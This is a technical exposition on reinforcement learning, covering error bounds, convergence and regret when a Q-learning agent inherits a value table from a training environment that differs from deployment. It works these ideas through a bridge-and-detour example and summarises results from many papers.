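A wrong entry costs a frozen agent nothing unless it changes the agent's choice. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if every entry is within ε of the true Q*, the greedy policy loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

compared with acting optimally. The agent picks the wrong action only if its entry is at least as high as the best action's. At worst, the wrong action's entry is too high by ε and the best action's is too low by ε, so the choice costs at most 2ε. The agent may make such a choice on every step, which brings in the factor 1/(1 − γ) again.

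At p = 0.2, the largest error in the bridge table is 22, so this bound allows a loss of up to 440, while the actual loss is 18.9. The estimate is much looser if the errors are unknown and have to be bounded first. Both outcomes of a crossing end the episode, so we can treat the failures as a change of 22 in the expected reward for Cross. The general reward bound then allows an error of up to 22 / (1 − 0.9) = 220, and with that error, Singh and Yee's formula allows a loss of up to 4,400.

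Lobel and Parr describe a way to avoid the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) when the agent's policy was optimal in training. Between the two environments, the value of the agent's policy changes, and so does the value of the policy that is optimal in deployment. The loss is at most the sum of these changes. The value of always taking Short fell from 9 to −10.8, a change of 19.8, and always taking Long is worth 8.1 in both environments, so the loss is at most 19.8. The true loss is 18.9, which is 0.9 lower because Short was worth 0.9 more than Long in training. Even with only the general reward bound, each of the two changes is at most 220, so the loss is at most 440 instead of 4,400.

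*A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves that a frozen agent's greedy policy stays optimal if every error in its Q-table is less than half the smallest action gap. Even if the best action's value is too low and another action's is too high, errors this small can't reverse their order. The proof also works with the gap taken from the training table, so an engineer can measure it there, provided that the table's values are accurate.

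On the bridge, Start is the only state with a choice of actions, and its action gap is 0.9. After the change, Short is worth 0.9 × (10 − 110p) = 9 − 99p, so its inherited value is wrong by 99p. This error is below half the gap, 0.45, when p is below 1/220. Short remains the better route until 9 − 99p falls to Long's value of 8.1, at p = 1/110, or about 0.9%. The general condition is twice as strict as necessary here because it also allows for an increase in Long's value.

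Just past the threshold, at p = 1%, the frozen agent loses an average of only 0.09 per episode, but it fails to cross once in every hundred trips, which never happens to an agent on the detour. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted reward need not mean that the agent has nearly succeeded at its task. In their example, the only aim is to reach a goal, and with a low enough discount factor, a policy that never reaches it can be worth almost as much as one that does. Even at γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fiftieth step adds only about 0.06 to the value of the starting state.

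### A distance for each state-action pair

The general reward bound is 220 for all five entries in the bridge table, even though three of them are still exactly right. This is because the bound is calculated as if the largest reward change anywhere could affect every entry.

Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, define a distance between two MDPs that has a separate value for each state-action pair. They first measure how much the two models differ at the pair itself:

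D(s, a) = |r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a)| + γ · Σ V₂*(s′) · |P₁(s′ | s, a) − P₂(s′ | s, a)|

V₂*(s′) is the optimal value of state s′ in the second environment, so a change in transitions counts for more if it involves valuable states. The full distance then adds the differences that the agent may meet later:

d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ · Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) · max d(s′, a′)

This equation has the same form as the Bellman equation, with model differences in place of rewards, so the same methods can solve it. The result depends on which environment comes first, so Lecarpentier and colleagues compute it in both orders and take the smaller number. They prove that the two environments' Q* values for the state-action pair differ by at most that number.

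For the bridge at p = 0.2, the only model difference is the change of 22 in the expected reward for Cross. The episode ends after Cross, so d(Bridge, Cross) = 22. Short has the same reward and next state as before, so its own model difference is zero, but it leads to Bridge. Its distance is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 22 = 19.8, which equals the error in its Q-table entry. The order of the environments makes no difference here. Lecarpentier and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but that only matters for the term with V₂*, which is zero because the transitions have not changed.

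| State and action | Inherited value | True value at p = 0.2 | Error | General bound | Local distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, Short | 9 | −10.8 | 19.8 | 220 | 19.8 |
| Start, Long | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 220 | 0 |
| Bridge, Cross | 10 | −12 | 22 | 220 | 22 |
| Detour1, Continue | 9 | 9 | 0 | 220 | 0 |
| Detour2, Continue | 10 | 10 | 0 | 220 | 0 |

The local distance is not always this accurate, because the maximum in its definition runs over all actions in the next state, including ones that no sensible agent would take. Suppose the agent could also jump off the bridge, for a reward of −50 in training and −100 in deployment. Jumping is the worse action in both environments, so the value of Short would not change, but the distance at Bridge would rise to 50 and the distance for Short to 45. Lecarpentier and colleagues use these distances in a learning algorithm, Lipschitz RMax, to set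 optimistic starting values for a new task.

### When nearby states have similar values

All the bounds so far compare transition probabilities state by state, which can exaggerate small changes. Suppose a move always took a robot to the same point and now takes it one centimetre to the left of that point. The old and new next-state distributions don't overlap, so ΔP has its largest possible value, 2, just as it would if the move now took the robot to another building.

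The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the states are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, which is one centimetre for the robot. If the value function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then the error from a single transition is at most L times the Wasserstein distance.

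Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use this to compare training and deployment over episodes of H steps without discounting. They take the average optimal value of the actions that a policy chooses at each step and bound the total difference between the two environments by

L · H · W(start states) + H² · L · (K + 1) · W(transitions)

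Each W is a Wasserstein distance between training and deployment, and K limits how quickly a change in transitions alters the states the agent visits. H² has the same role as 1/(1 − γ)² in the discounted bounds. Start states appear here because they affect which values go into the average, even though they have no effect on Q*. A change of up to φ in each reward adds H(H + 1)φ to the bound on the overall difference between the policy's losses in training and deployment.

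Qian and colleagues used two small grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking, to test the prediction that bigger shifts do more harm. The environment replaced between 0% and 70% of a neural-network agent's actions with random ones during training, and none in deployment. The difference between the agent's training and deployment losses grew with the randomness in training. This supports the direction of the prediction but does not test how close the bound is to the real loss.

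Two other papers replace the worst case with an average. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) bounds the error in a fixed policy's value by the model differences at the state-action pairs the policy visits. Its exact formula for the discounted case gives 0.9 × (−22) = −19.8 for the policy that always takes Short and zero for the policy that always takes Long. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) averages the Wasserstein distance over recorded data instead. Its bound includes an extra coverage factor because a policy may often visit state-action pairs that are rare in the data.

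*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) develops a Wasserstein-based distance between states in environments that may have different states and actions. This distance limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ, but that limit alone is of little use for judging a frozen agent. In the bridge example, the optimal value at Start falls only from 9 to 8.1 because an optimal agent switches to the detour, which a frozen agent cannot do. The paper therefore also bounds the loss of a transferred policy. With suitably matched actions, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between matched states, plus (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the policy's largest loss in training. At γ = 0.9, the second factor is 19, so if the policy was at most 0.1 short of optimal in training, the second term allows a loss of up to 1.9 after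 transfer, in addition to the loss allowed by the first.

The weak point of most Wasserstein bounds is the assumption that nearby states have similar values. *Dual-Frontier* calls this assumption indispensable, but the bridge example shows the problem with it. Although the bridge and the river below it may be a few metres apart, their values differ enormously, so L would have to be very large.

Smooth rewards and movements do not guarantee smooth values. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the state is a number x that doubles on every step until it reaches 1. If the reward is also x and γ is 0.9, an agent that starts at exactly 0 stays there and earns nothing. One that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 after ten steps, and its starting state is worth about 3.9. The values become steeper as x approaches 0, so no finite Lipschitz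 constant L works. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* derives smooth values from smooth rewards and dynamics, but this can only hold if discounting shrinks differences between states faster than the dynamics enlarge them. The counterexample fails this condition because each step doubles the difference and discounting removes only a tenth of it.

### Without knowing the deployment environment

All these bounds need some measure of how much the environment has changed. Sometimes a few measurements are enough. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) considers environments whose transition probabilities are weighted combinations of known patterns, such as movement under different wind conditions, and bounds the change in transitions using the change in the weights. This still requires measuring the new weights, and the combination has to describe the new environment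 correctly.

When nothing is known about a state-action pair, only a worst-case bound is possible. Lecarpentier and colleagues use the largest difference that any possible environment could produce. For rewards between 0 and 1, this may give no better upper limit on a value than 1/(1 − γ), which was already known before training. Similarly, an engineer who knows only that a crossing either succeeds or fails can conclude only that the value of Cross is between −100 and 10.

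Singh and Yee concede that nobody can compute the ε in their bound without knowing the true optimal values, so they suggest estimating it from the Bellman equation. If δ is the largest gap between an entry and its average update target in the new environment, no entry is wrong by more than δ / (1 − γ). An agent can estimate δ from experience, but only by trying the actions. In the bridge example, Short also passes this check at first, because its entry is 9 and its target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, although its true value is −10.8. Only the entry for Cross fails, and the agent has to cross the bridge to discover this.

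The bounds are more useful in reverse, to work out how reliable the bridge has to be. Short is the right choice if p is below 1/110. If p were 1/110 or higher, the chance of 329 successful crossings in a row would be under 5%, so such a run would be good evidence that the policy is still optimal. An engineer who relied on the general reward bound and the action-gap condition would need to show that p is below about 1/2,440, which would take around 7,300 successful crossings. Neither test would provide evidence about rain if all the crossings took place in dry weather.

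Most of these bounds also limit the size of an error but not its direction. If the expected reward for Cross had risen by 22 instead of falling, the local distance for Short would again be 19.8. The inherited entry would be just as wrong, but a frozen agent would still take the best route.

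## Can a learning agent correct wrong inherited values?

An agent that continues to learn can in principle correct all the errors in its inherited Q-table, while a frozen agent keeps them. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning converges to the Q* of the agent's current environment from any initial table. However, an agent that always acts greedily does not meet the conditions of the proof.

### Convergence from any starting table

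The theorem applies to an agent that stores its values in a table and acts in a fixed, finite MDP with γ below 1. Every entry converges to its true value with probability 1 if:

- no reward exceeds some fixed size
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often
- for each state-action pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number

The condition on step sizes rules out those that shrink too fast or too slowly. Suppose the step sizes for Cross were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.64. The inherited 10 would never lose more than half its weight, and if the bridge always failed, the entry would settle at −45 instead of −100. With a constant step size, the entry would never settle. If α were 0.1 and the bridge failed on one crossing in five, the entry for Cross would average the correct value of −12 but keep fluctuating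 with a standard deviation of about 10. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on avoid both problems.

Watkins and Dayan explain their proof with a deck of cards. Each card records one experience, including the step size, and the latest card is on top. The bottom card contains the whole starting table. To take action a in state s, a player looks through the deck for the first card that records a in s. The player then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to that card's step size. On heads, the player receives the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the inherited value and stops.

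The agent's current Q-table contains exactly the optimal values of this game. For example, after two falls from the bridge at α = 0.1, a player who chooses Cross reaches the bottom card with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Cross is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 100 = −10.9, which is also what two Q-learning updates give. As the deck grows, a player can take more steps before having much chance of reaching the bottom, and discounting shrinks the effect of anything that happens that late. The game therefore comes to resemble the real environment, and the starting table stops affecting the game's optimal values.

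A greedy agent breaks the requirement to try every action, and if its step size is constant, it breaks the step-size condition too. Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many trials may seem strong, but they say no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker requirement. Meeting it can mean repeated falls. If the bridge always fails, an agent with ε = 0.1 that has already learned to prefer the detour still heads for the bridge in 5% of its episodes and falls every time. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always try again, which is false if the first fall destroys it.

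### Why low values last longer than high ones

A greedy agent lowers entries that are too high by acting on them, but it may never try an action whose entry is too low. Suppose the bridge always failed in training and the agent learned the exact values of −100 for Cross, −90 for Short and 8.1 for Long. Somebody then repairs the bridge, so Short is now worth 9. A greedy agent still chooses Long every time and loses 0.9 per episode. Its entry for Long is correct, so it never gets evidence that the other entries are wrong.

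Random exploration solves this problem, but slowly. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes Short in 5% of its episodes. At α = 0.1, it has to cross the bridge 65 times before the entry for Short exceeds 8.1, which takes about 1,300 episodes on average. It needs this many crossings because the entry starts 99 too low and has to come within 0.9 of the true value.

Sutton and Barto show the same asymmetry with two mazes, using a version of Dyna called Dyna-Q. The only reward is at the goal. In the blocking maze, the agent first learns a short path around one end of a barrier. After 1,000 steps, that path closes and a longer one opens at the other end. The agent earns nothing for a while as it wanders behind the barrier, but it eventually finds the new path.

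In the shortcut maze, a shorter path opens after 3,000 steps and the old one remains usable. Dyna-Q never switched to the shorter path. Its model contained no shortcut, so more planning made the agent less likely to look for one. Random exploration was also unlikely to find the new path, because that would have taken a long series of exploratory moves. The repaired bridge is an easier case, since a single exploratory choice at Start is enough to test it.

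A variant called Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut. During planning, it adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for an action the agent has not tried for τ steps, where κ is a small constant. The bonus grows until the agent tries the action again. Sutton and Barto say such tests are often worthwhile. In a maze, a wasted test only takes time, but at the bridge it may bring a penalty of 100.

### How often the agent falls

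Now suppose the bridge was reliable in training but always fails after deployment, so p = 1. Short is worth −90, but the agent inherits a value of 9 for it. The agent always acts greedily and updates its table with α = 0.1.

| Trip | Route | Entry for Short afterwards | Entry for Cross afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | Bridge | 9 | −1 |
| 2 | Bridge | 8.01 | −10.9 |
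| 3 | Detour | 8.01 | −10.9 |

On the first trip, the agent updates Short as soon as it arrives at Bridge. Cross still has the value 10, so the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and Short stays at 9. The agent then falls, which lowers only the entry for Cross. On the second trip, the target for Short is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and the entry drops to 9 + 0.1 × (−0.9 − 9) = 8.01. This is below the 8.1 for Long, but the agent is already at Bridge and falls again. Even a step size of 1 would not prevent the second fall, because the loss reaches the values at Start only on the second trip, after the agent has chosen Short again.

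Smaller step sizes cause many more falls:

| Step size | Falls before the agent switches | Short at that point | Cross at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 8.01 | −10.9 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 8.05 | −5.4 |
| 0.001 | 142 | 8.10 | −4.6 |

At α = 0.01, the first fall lowers Cross to 8.9. A route to a state worth 8.9 is worth 0.9 × 8.9 = 8.01, so the table already contains enough information to reject the bridge. But the entry for Short moves only 1% of the way to its target on each trip, and the target is itself falling slowly. After n falls, the entry is

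Q(Start, Short) = −90 + 99 · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + (n − 1)α)

When nα is small, this is a drop of about 99(nα)²/2, so the first few falls hardly affect the agent's choice of route. It switches only after roughly 0.14/α falls.

The agent can learn faster by reusing its memories. At α = 0.01, replaying the first trip 14 times would change the table as much as 14 more falls, and the agent would take the detour on its second trip. Watkins and Dayan point out that such reuse biases learning towards the outcomes the agent happened to experience. If the bridge failed only once in a thousand crossings, an agent that kept replaying its one fall would abandon the bridge even though it was still the best route.

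After the agent switches, it acts correctly, but some of its values are still wrong. At α = 0.1, the entry for Short stays at 8.01, about 98 too high, because the agent no longer takes that action. If the reward at the end of the detour later dropped from 10 to 9.8, the entry for Long would decrease towards 7.94. Once that entry was below 8.01, the agent would go back to the bridge and fall again.

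### Old visit counts and small steps

Many learning programs reduce an entry's step size as its number of updates grows. For example, a step size of 1/n for the nth update makes each entry the plain average of its targets. If an engineer copies the update counts along with the values, the new agent also starts with the small step sizes.

If the agent inherits counts of 1,000 for both Short and Cross and the bridge always fails, it falls 153 times before it switches. With counts of 10,000, it falls about 1,520 times. If the engineer keeps the values but resets the counts to zero, the agent falls only twice. The highest counts usually belong to the actions the agent took most in training, so the entries that most affect its behavior are the slowest to change.

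Large steps correct overly high values quickly, but when outcomes are random, they can also produce overly low values that a greedy agent never corrects. Suppose the bridge fails on 0.5% of crossings, so that Short is worth 8.505 and is still the better route. At α = 0.1, a single failure lowers Cross from 10 to −1, and the next trip lowers Short to 8.01. A greedy agent then takes the detour forever. At α = 0.01, one failure lowers Short by at most about 0.37 if the crossings after it succeed, so the agent keeps using the bridge. Several failures close together could still make it abandon the bridge permanently.

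Theoretical work describes a similar trade-off between error left over from the starting table and random variation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves limits on how fast Q-learning can converge. Step sizes that are too small for the number of updates leave the estimates wrong on average, and step sizes that are too large make them vary too much.

*From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) found the same pattern in simulations of a form of Q-learning that maximises the average reward per step. Larger step sizes removed the initial error faster but left more variance. The task had 20 states and 10 actions, and the results were averaged over 500 runs of 400,000 steps. The agent chose its actions uniformly at random, so it tested low entries as often as high ones, and the results provide little evidence about a greedy agent.

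Some direct evidence also supports resetting the counts. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained agents to control traffic lights on a simulated road. In one test, they reset a Q-learning agent's update counts once, after 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and kept its values. This raised its average return over the first 100,000 steps by 1.0 or 1.2 points, in a task where the final return was about 64. The road had not changed, so the test shows only that a reset can help an agent correct inaccurate early estimates.

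### Starting values as extra rewards

Adding a potential Φ(s) to the starting table has the same effect on learning as potential-based shaping. Wiewiora proves this by comparing two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences with the same step sizes. Agent A starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward on top of the ordinary reward, while Agent B starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the ordinary reward.

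The proof shows by induction that the two tables always change by the same amount. Suppose this has been true so far, and consider the next update.

1. Agent A's shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the difference between its target and its current entry.
2. Agent B's entries for s′ are all higher than agent A's by Φ(s′). The highest entry is therefore also higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to the target.
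3. Agent B's current entry is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s) from the difference between target and entry.
4. Both differences have therefore changed by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so both agents make the same update.

The potential adds the same amount to every entry in a state, so the agents also choose actions in the same way. This holds for greedy and ε-greedy policies, and for any other policy that depends only on the differences between a state's entries.

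A potential has one value per state, while the entries in a full Q* table also differ by action. Adding a single number Φ(Start) to two zeros can't give both 9 and 8.1. Because Q₀ can be any table, we can split Q* into two parts. The best value in each state becomes the potential, and the amount by which each action falls short of it goes into Q₀ as a negative number. In the bridge example, Φ(Start) is 9 and Φ(Bridge) is 10, while Q₀ has 0 for Short and Cross and −0.9 for Long.

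An agent that starts from this Q₀ and receives the shaping rewards also falls twice when p = 1 and α = 0.1. The first trip lowers its entry for Cross from 0 to −11, and the second lowers its entry for Short to −0.99, just below the −0.9 for Long. These are the same changes as in the copied table.

Wiewiora's result therefore lets an engineer replace the state values in an inherited table with shaping rewards, but not the differences between actions. Those differences determine which actions a greedy agent tries first and which it may never try, so the agent may never find the optimal policy even though shaping leaves that policy unchanged.

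An engineer could instead copy only the best value in each state and use it for every action there. Short and Long would both start at 9, and in the training environment the agent would take the detour at most once before settling on Short. This would give each action at Start a chance of being tried, but it would not solve the problem of the repaired bridge. Cross would still start at −100, and after one trip across the bridge, the agent would go back to the detour.

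### Environments that keep changing

Watkins and Dayan's theorem assumes that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. Csáji and Monostori extend the result to environments that keep changing within limits. In the long run, the transitions and expected rewards must stay within ΔP and Δr of those in some fixed base environment. Larger changes are allowed as long as there are only finitely many of them. Under the usual conditions on step sizes and with noise of limited variance, Q-learning from any starting table eventually stays within a distance of

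4d / (1 − γ), where d = γ · R · ΔP / (1 − γ)² + Δr / (1 − γ)

from the Q* of the base environment. Here R is the largest expected reward in the base environment, ignoring its sign, and d is the sum of the earlier bounds for changes in transitions and rewards. If the environment eventually stops changing, d can be zero, and the values converge exactly.

The radius can be far larger than the actual error. Suppose the bridge's failure rate keeps changing between 0 and 0.5%. With a base rate of 0.25%, the expected reward for Cross stays within 0.275 of 9.725. At γ = 0.9, d is 2.75 and the radius is 110, but the entry for Cross would end up within 0.275 of its base value.

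One reason is that Csáji and Monostori's general theorem covers many kinds of update besides Q-learning. In one of their examples, two update rules alternate, one with a target of 1 and the other with a target of −1. Each overshoots its target, and the estimate, which starts at 0, ends up swinging between about −19 and 19. Q-learning can't overshoot a fixed target this way, because each update moves an entry at most as far as the target.

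The theorem also gives no limit on how long recovery takes. If the bridge collapses after the agent has crossed it 10,000 times, the step sizes are already small, so the agent needs about as many falls to switch as an agent that inherited a count of 10,000.

An environment may also switch between modes that the agent cannot see. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that Q-learning can still converge to a single table. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often in each mode, with suitable step sizes. But that table may be wrong for every mode, as the single entry of 7.8 in the rain example is wrong on both dry and wet days.

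Corazza and colleagues avoid this problem by learning what causes the switch. In one of their simulated tasks, a patient starts to recover after the agent visits several gene sites in a particular order. The agent can't observe this change, so it keeps a hypothesis about the order and uses it to track its progress. When an episode contradicts the hypothesis, the agent builds a new one. It then fills in the new Q-table by copying values from the states in the old hypothesis that best match the new ones.

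Corazza and colleagues prove that the values still converge to Q*, whatever numbers the program copies. The program replaces its hypothesis only finitely many times, so after the last replacement the agent is an ordinary Q-learner with an unusual starting table. The proof requires that the probability of exploration stay above a fixed minimum while the program is searching for the right hypothesis, and that the usual conditions for Q-learning hold afterwards.

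In their experiments, copying made learning faster but did not improve the final result. They compared the algorithm with a version that reset its values and restarted its exploration schedule after each new hypothesis. Over the first 100,000 of 500,000 steps, the average return was 15.5 points higher with copying in the gene task and 4.5 points higher in the traffic task. By the end of training, the difference was less than one point in both tasks.

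## How much learning does a good start save, and what guarantees it?

Under Watkins and Dayan's conditions, Q-learning reaches the right values from any starting table, so their theorem can't show how much learning a good table saves. Researchers usually measure that saving by regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with acting optimally from the start.

Suppose again that the bridge always fails and that a greedy agent learns with α = 0.1. Each fall returns 8.1 − (−90) = 98.1 less than the detour. With the inherited table, the agent falls twice, so its regret is 196.2. An agent that starts from zeros and breaks ties at random sometimes learns about the detour first, so it falls about 1.56 times on average, for a regret of about 153. In the unchanged training environment, the agent with the inherited table has no regret, while the agent that starts from zeros has a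 31% chance of settling on the detour and losing 0.9 in every later episode.

The same table can therefore be a perfect start or worse than starting from zeros. Any guarantee requires an assumption about how the old values relate to the new environment.

### When only one entry is wrong

Tkachuk, Ganapathi Subramanian and Taylor (2021), in *The Effect of Q-function Reuse on the Total Regret*, studied an almost perfect start. In their setting, each episode lasts H steps, and rewards are undiscounted and lie between 0 and 1. The agent keeps a separate value for each state, action and step.

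Their baseline is a version of Q-learning that starts every entry at H, the most an episode can pay. Each update adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience of the action, so rarely tried actions keep high entries. With S states and A actions, the regret of this algorithm over T steps is at most about

√(H⁴ · S · A · T · ι)

where ι is a logarithmic factor. Because the bound grows with √T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

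Tkachuk and colleagues then assume that every entry equals Q* except one, which belongs to an action at the first step of the episode and starts at H. The agent knows which entry this is and never updates any other. Its regret is at most about

√(H² · T · ι′)

with a slightly smaller logarithm ι′. The number of states and actions has disappeared. In a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the new bound is about 200 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

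The agent has only one action left to test. After n trials, the entry for that action is too high by at most about √(H³ι′/n), which also limits how much the agent can lose by choosing it again. Adding these limits over K episodes gives a total loss of at most about √(H³Kι′), which equals √(H²Tι′) because T = HK.

A new action is the natural example. If the ferry described earlier opens at Start, the five old entries stay exact, and the agent only has to learn the ferry's value. But Tkachuk and colleagues call their assumption strong and say it is generally unrealistic for a transferred table, because agents rarely learn Q* exactly. The engineer must also know which entry is wrong.

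The experiment used a row of three states, where the agent could move left or right and earned 1 whenever it moved into or stayed in the rightmost state. Each run had 500 episodes of three steps, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. Regret per episode reached zero fastest when the agent updated only the doubtful entry. An agent that started from the same table but updated every entry learned more slowly. In this algorithm, the step size for an entry's first update is 1, so an agent whose visit counts start at zero overwrites each inherited value the first time it updates that entry.

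### Predictions that may be wrong anywhere

Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, drop the requirement that the engineer know where the errors are. They treat the inherited table's entries as predictions of Q*, any of which may be wrong, and study which errors matter.

Their first example has one state and A actions. The best action has an average reward of 1, and every other action has an average reward of 1 − Δ. If the table contains 1 − Δ for every action, only the best action's entry is wrong, but the table doesn't show which action that is. Any algorithm then has a regret of order A/Δ, the same as with no table. If the one wrong entry instead belongs to an unknown inferior action, Golowich and Moitra's algorithm has a regret of only about 1/Δ. With 10 actions and Δ = 0.05, these figures are 200 and 20, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

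The number of correct entries is therefore a poor measure of a table's usefulness. The agent needs a table in which, for every state, the best action's entry is at least as high as that action's true value, a property Golowich and Moitra call distillation. This is the same test as "best action's entry optimistic" in the earlier comparison of changed environments.

A table that passes can still mislead the agent with entries that are too high. Golowich and Moitra collect these in the fooling set. Writing V*(s) for the true value of the best action in state s, an entry belongs to the fooling set if either of these holds:

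- it belongs to an inferior action and is at least V*(s)
- it belongs to the best action and is greater than V*(s)

If an inferior action's entry is wrong but still below V*(s), it does no harm, because the best action looks better.

When the crossing fails one time in five, the copied bridge table is a distillation because no best action is undervalued. The best action at Start is now Long, whose entry of 8.1 is exact. The only action at Bridge is Cross, whose entry of 10 is far above its true value of −12. The fooling set contains Cross, and it also contains Short, whose entry of 9 is higher than Long's 8.1. In the earlier example of the repaired bridge, the table is not a distillation because Short is undervalued.

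Golowich and Moitra prove that, for tables known to be distillations, the size of the fooling set can replace the total number of state-action pairs in the regret bound. If the fooling set contains only 1% of the pairs, the bound falls to about a tenth of its usual size, ignoring factors of H. They prove a similar result for bounds that depend on the action gaps, counting only the gaps in the fooling set.

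The condition can also hold approximately, but even small undervaluations weaken the guarantee considerably. If each state has an action that is nearly optimal and whose entry is not much too low, with a combined shortfall of at most ε, the regret bound gains a term of 4ε(H + 1)HT. This term grows in proportion to T, so it soon dominates the bound. With 10 steps per episode and ε = 0.001, it adds 0.44 per step to the bound, while the maximum reward per step is 1.

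### The price of protection

An engineer usually can't tell whether a table is a distillation, so Golowich and Moitra use a parameter λ between 0 and 1 to limit the damage from undervalued actions.

The version for a single state works as follows:

1. For the first λT steps, the agent ignores the predictions and explores by the ordinary method, choosing the action with the highest upper confidence limit.
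2. It keeps a confidence interval for each action's average reward.
3. After the exploration phase, it chooses the action with the highest prediction, but first moves any prediction that lies outside its interval to the nearest end.

This is harder with many states because an error at one step spreads to the values of earlier steps. Each state therefore has its own exploration phase, and these phases may end at different times.

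In the one-state version, the regret is about √(AT/λ) at worst, and about √(λAT) if the table is a distillation with no fooling entries. Without predictions it would be about √(AT), or roughly 3,160 for 10 actions and a million steps. Setting λ to 0.01 cuts that bound tenfold, to 316, if the predictions are good and raises it tenfold, to 31,600, if they are bad. At the smallest λ the theorem allows, A/T, the worst-case bound is T, which offers no protection.

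Protection against a wrong table adds little regret in some cases. Suppose every inferior action in the environment is worse than the best one by at least some fixed amount. With λ = √(SA/T), regret hardly grows with T if the table is exactly right, and stays near the usual √(SAT) if it is wrong. But the engineer seldom knows the gaps between actions, and so can't calculate the regret that a given λ will lead to. Golowich and Moitra offer a second version of the algorithm, in which the engineer chooses an acceptable worst-case regret and the algorithm sets the trade-off from that.

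Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that without further information, no algorithm can use old values when they are right and lose nothing when they are wrong, even in a task with one state and two actions. They compare two environments with the same old data, in which the first action was slightly better. That action is still better in one environment, but the second action is now better in the other.

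An algorithm can benefit from the data in the first environment only by rarely trying the second action, so in the second environment it gathers too little evidence to notice that this action has improved. For instance, if the old difference between the actions was T^(−1/4), ordinary exploration has regret of order T^(1/4) · log T in the first environment. Any algorithm that improves on this by a power of T must have regret of order at least T^(3/4) in some version of the second. This holds even with unlimited old data, which in a one-state task amounts to having the exact old Q*.

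Cheung and Lyu get around the impossibility by giving the agent a number V for each action, an upper limit on how much its average reward has changed. Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, computes two optimistic estimates of the action's reward. One uses only new samples. The other pools N_old old samples with N_new new ones and adds a margin of

√(2 log(2t/δ) / (N_new + N_old)) + V · N_old / (N_new + N_old)

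where t is the current step and δ sets the confidence level. The second term allows for the change. Both estimates are upper limits with high probability, so the agent can safely use the smaller one.

Suppose an action has 1,000 old samples and 10 new ones, V is 0.1, and 2 log(2t/δ) is 10. The margin is 1 for the new samples alone and 0.20 for the pooled samples, so the old data help. After 1,000 new samples, with the logarithm held fixed, the margin is 0.10 for the new samples alone and 0.12 for the pooled samples, so the old data are of little further use. If V is infinite, MIN-UCB becomes the ordinary method.

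In tasks with many states, the limit on the change may have to be very small. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, an agent with data from an old environment needs on the order of H³SA/ε² new samples to find a policy within ε of optimal in a new one, about as many as an agent without the data. This holds even if no action's next-state probabilities have changed by more than 48ε/H², measured as ΔP/2. With H = 10 steps per episode and ε = 0.01, that is less than half a percentage point.

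Qu and colleagues reduce the learning needed when every state-action pair has either kept its old transitions or changed by at least a known amount. The agent can then find the changed pairs and rely on old data for the rest. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* that real changes may be smaller than that amount, and that an agent may be unable to reach every changed region safely.

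Their own algorithm extends the MIN-UCB idea to many states. It requires an upper limit ν on the total change in transition probabilities for each state-action pair, and it uses the smaller of two optimistic estimates of Q*. Their guarantee assumes that ν is below 1/H, where H is the number of steps per episode. Under that assumption, old data about an action reduce regret only if H³ν is smaller than the action gap. With 10 steps per episode and a gap of 1, ν must be below 0.001. Because each pair has its own limit, rather than one for the whole environment, the data are still useful for pairs that meet this condition even when others have changed a lot.

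Even without a small limit on how much the tasks differ, transfer can be guaranteed to help if the difference has a simple structure. *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes that the two tasks' transition models differ only in a sparse component, meaning one with few nonzero parts. With about N² old episodes for N new ones (about a million for 1,000), the regret depends on this difference and not on the full size of the model. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (2026) shows that the agent may need to explore only to learn how the tasks differ over a single step. This requires old data that cover the relevant situations and an accurate estimate of how often each occurs in the two tasks.

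### Why some algorithms need optimistic values

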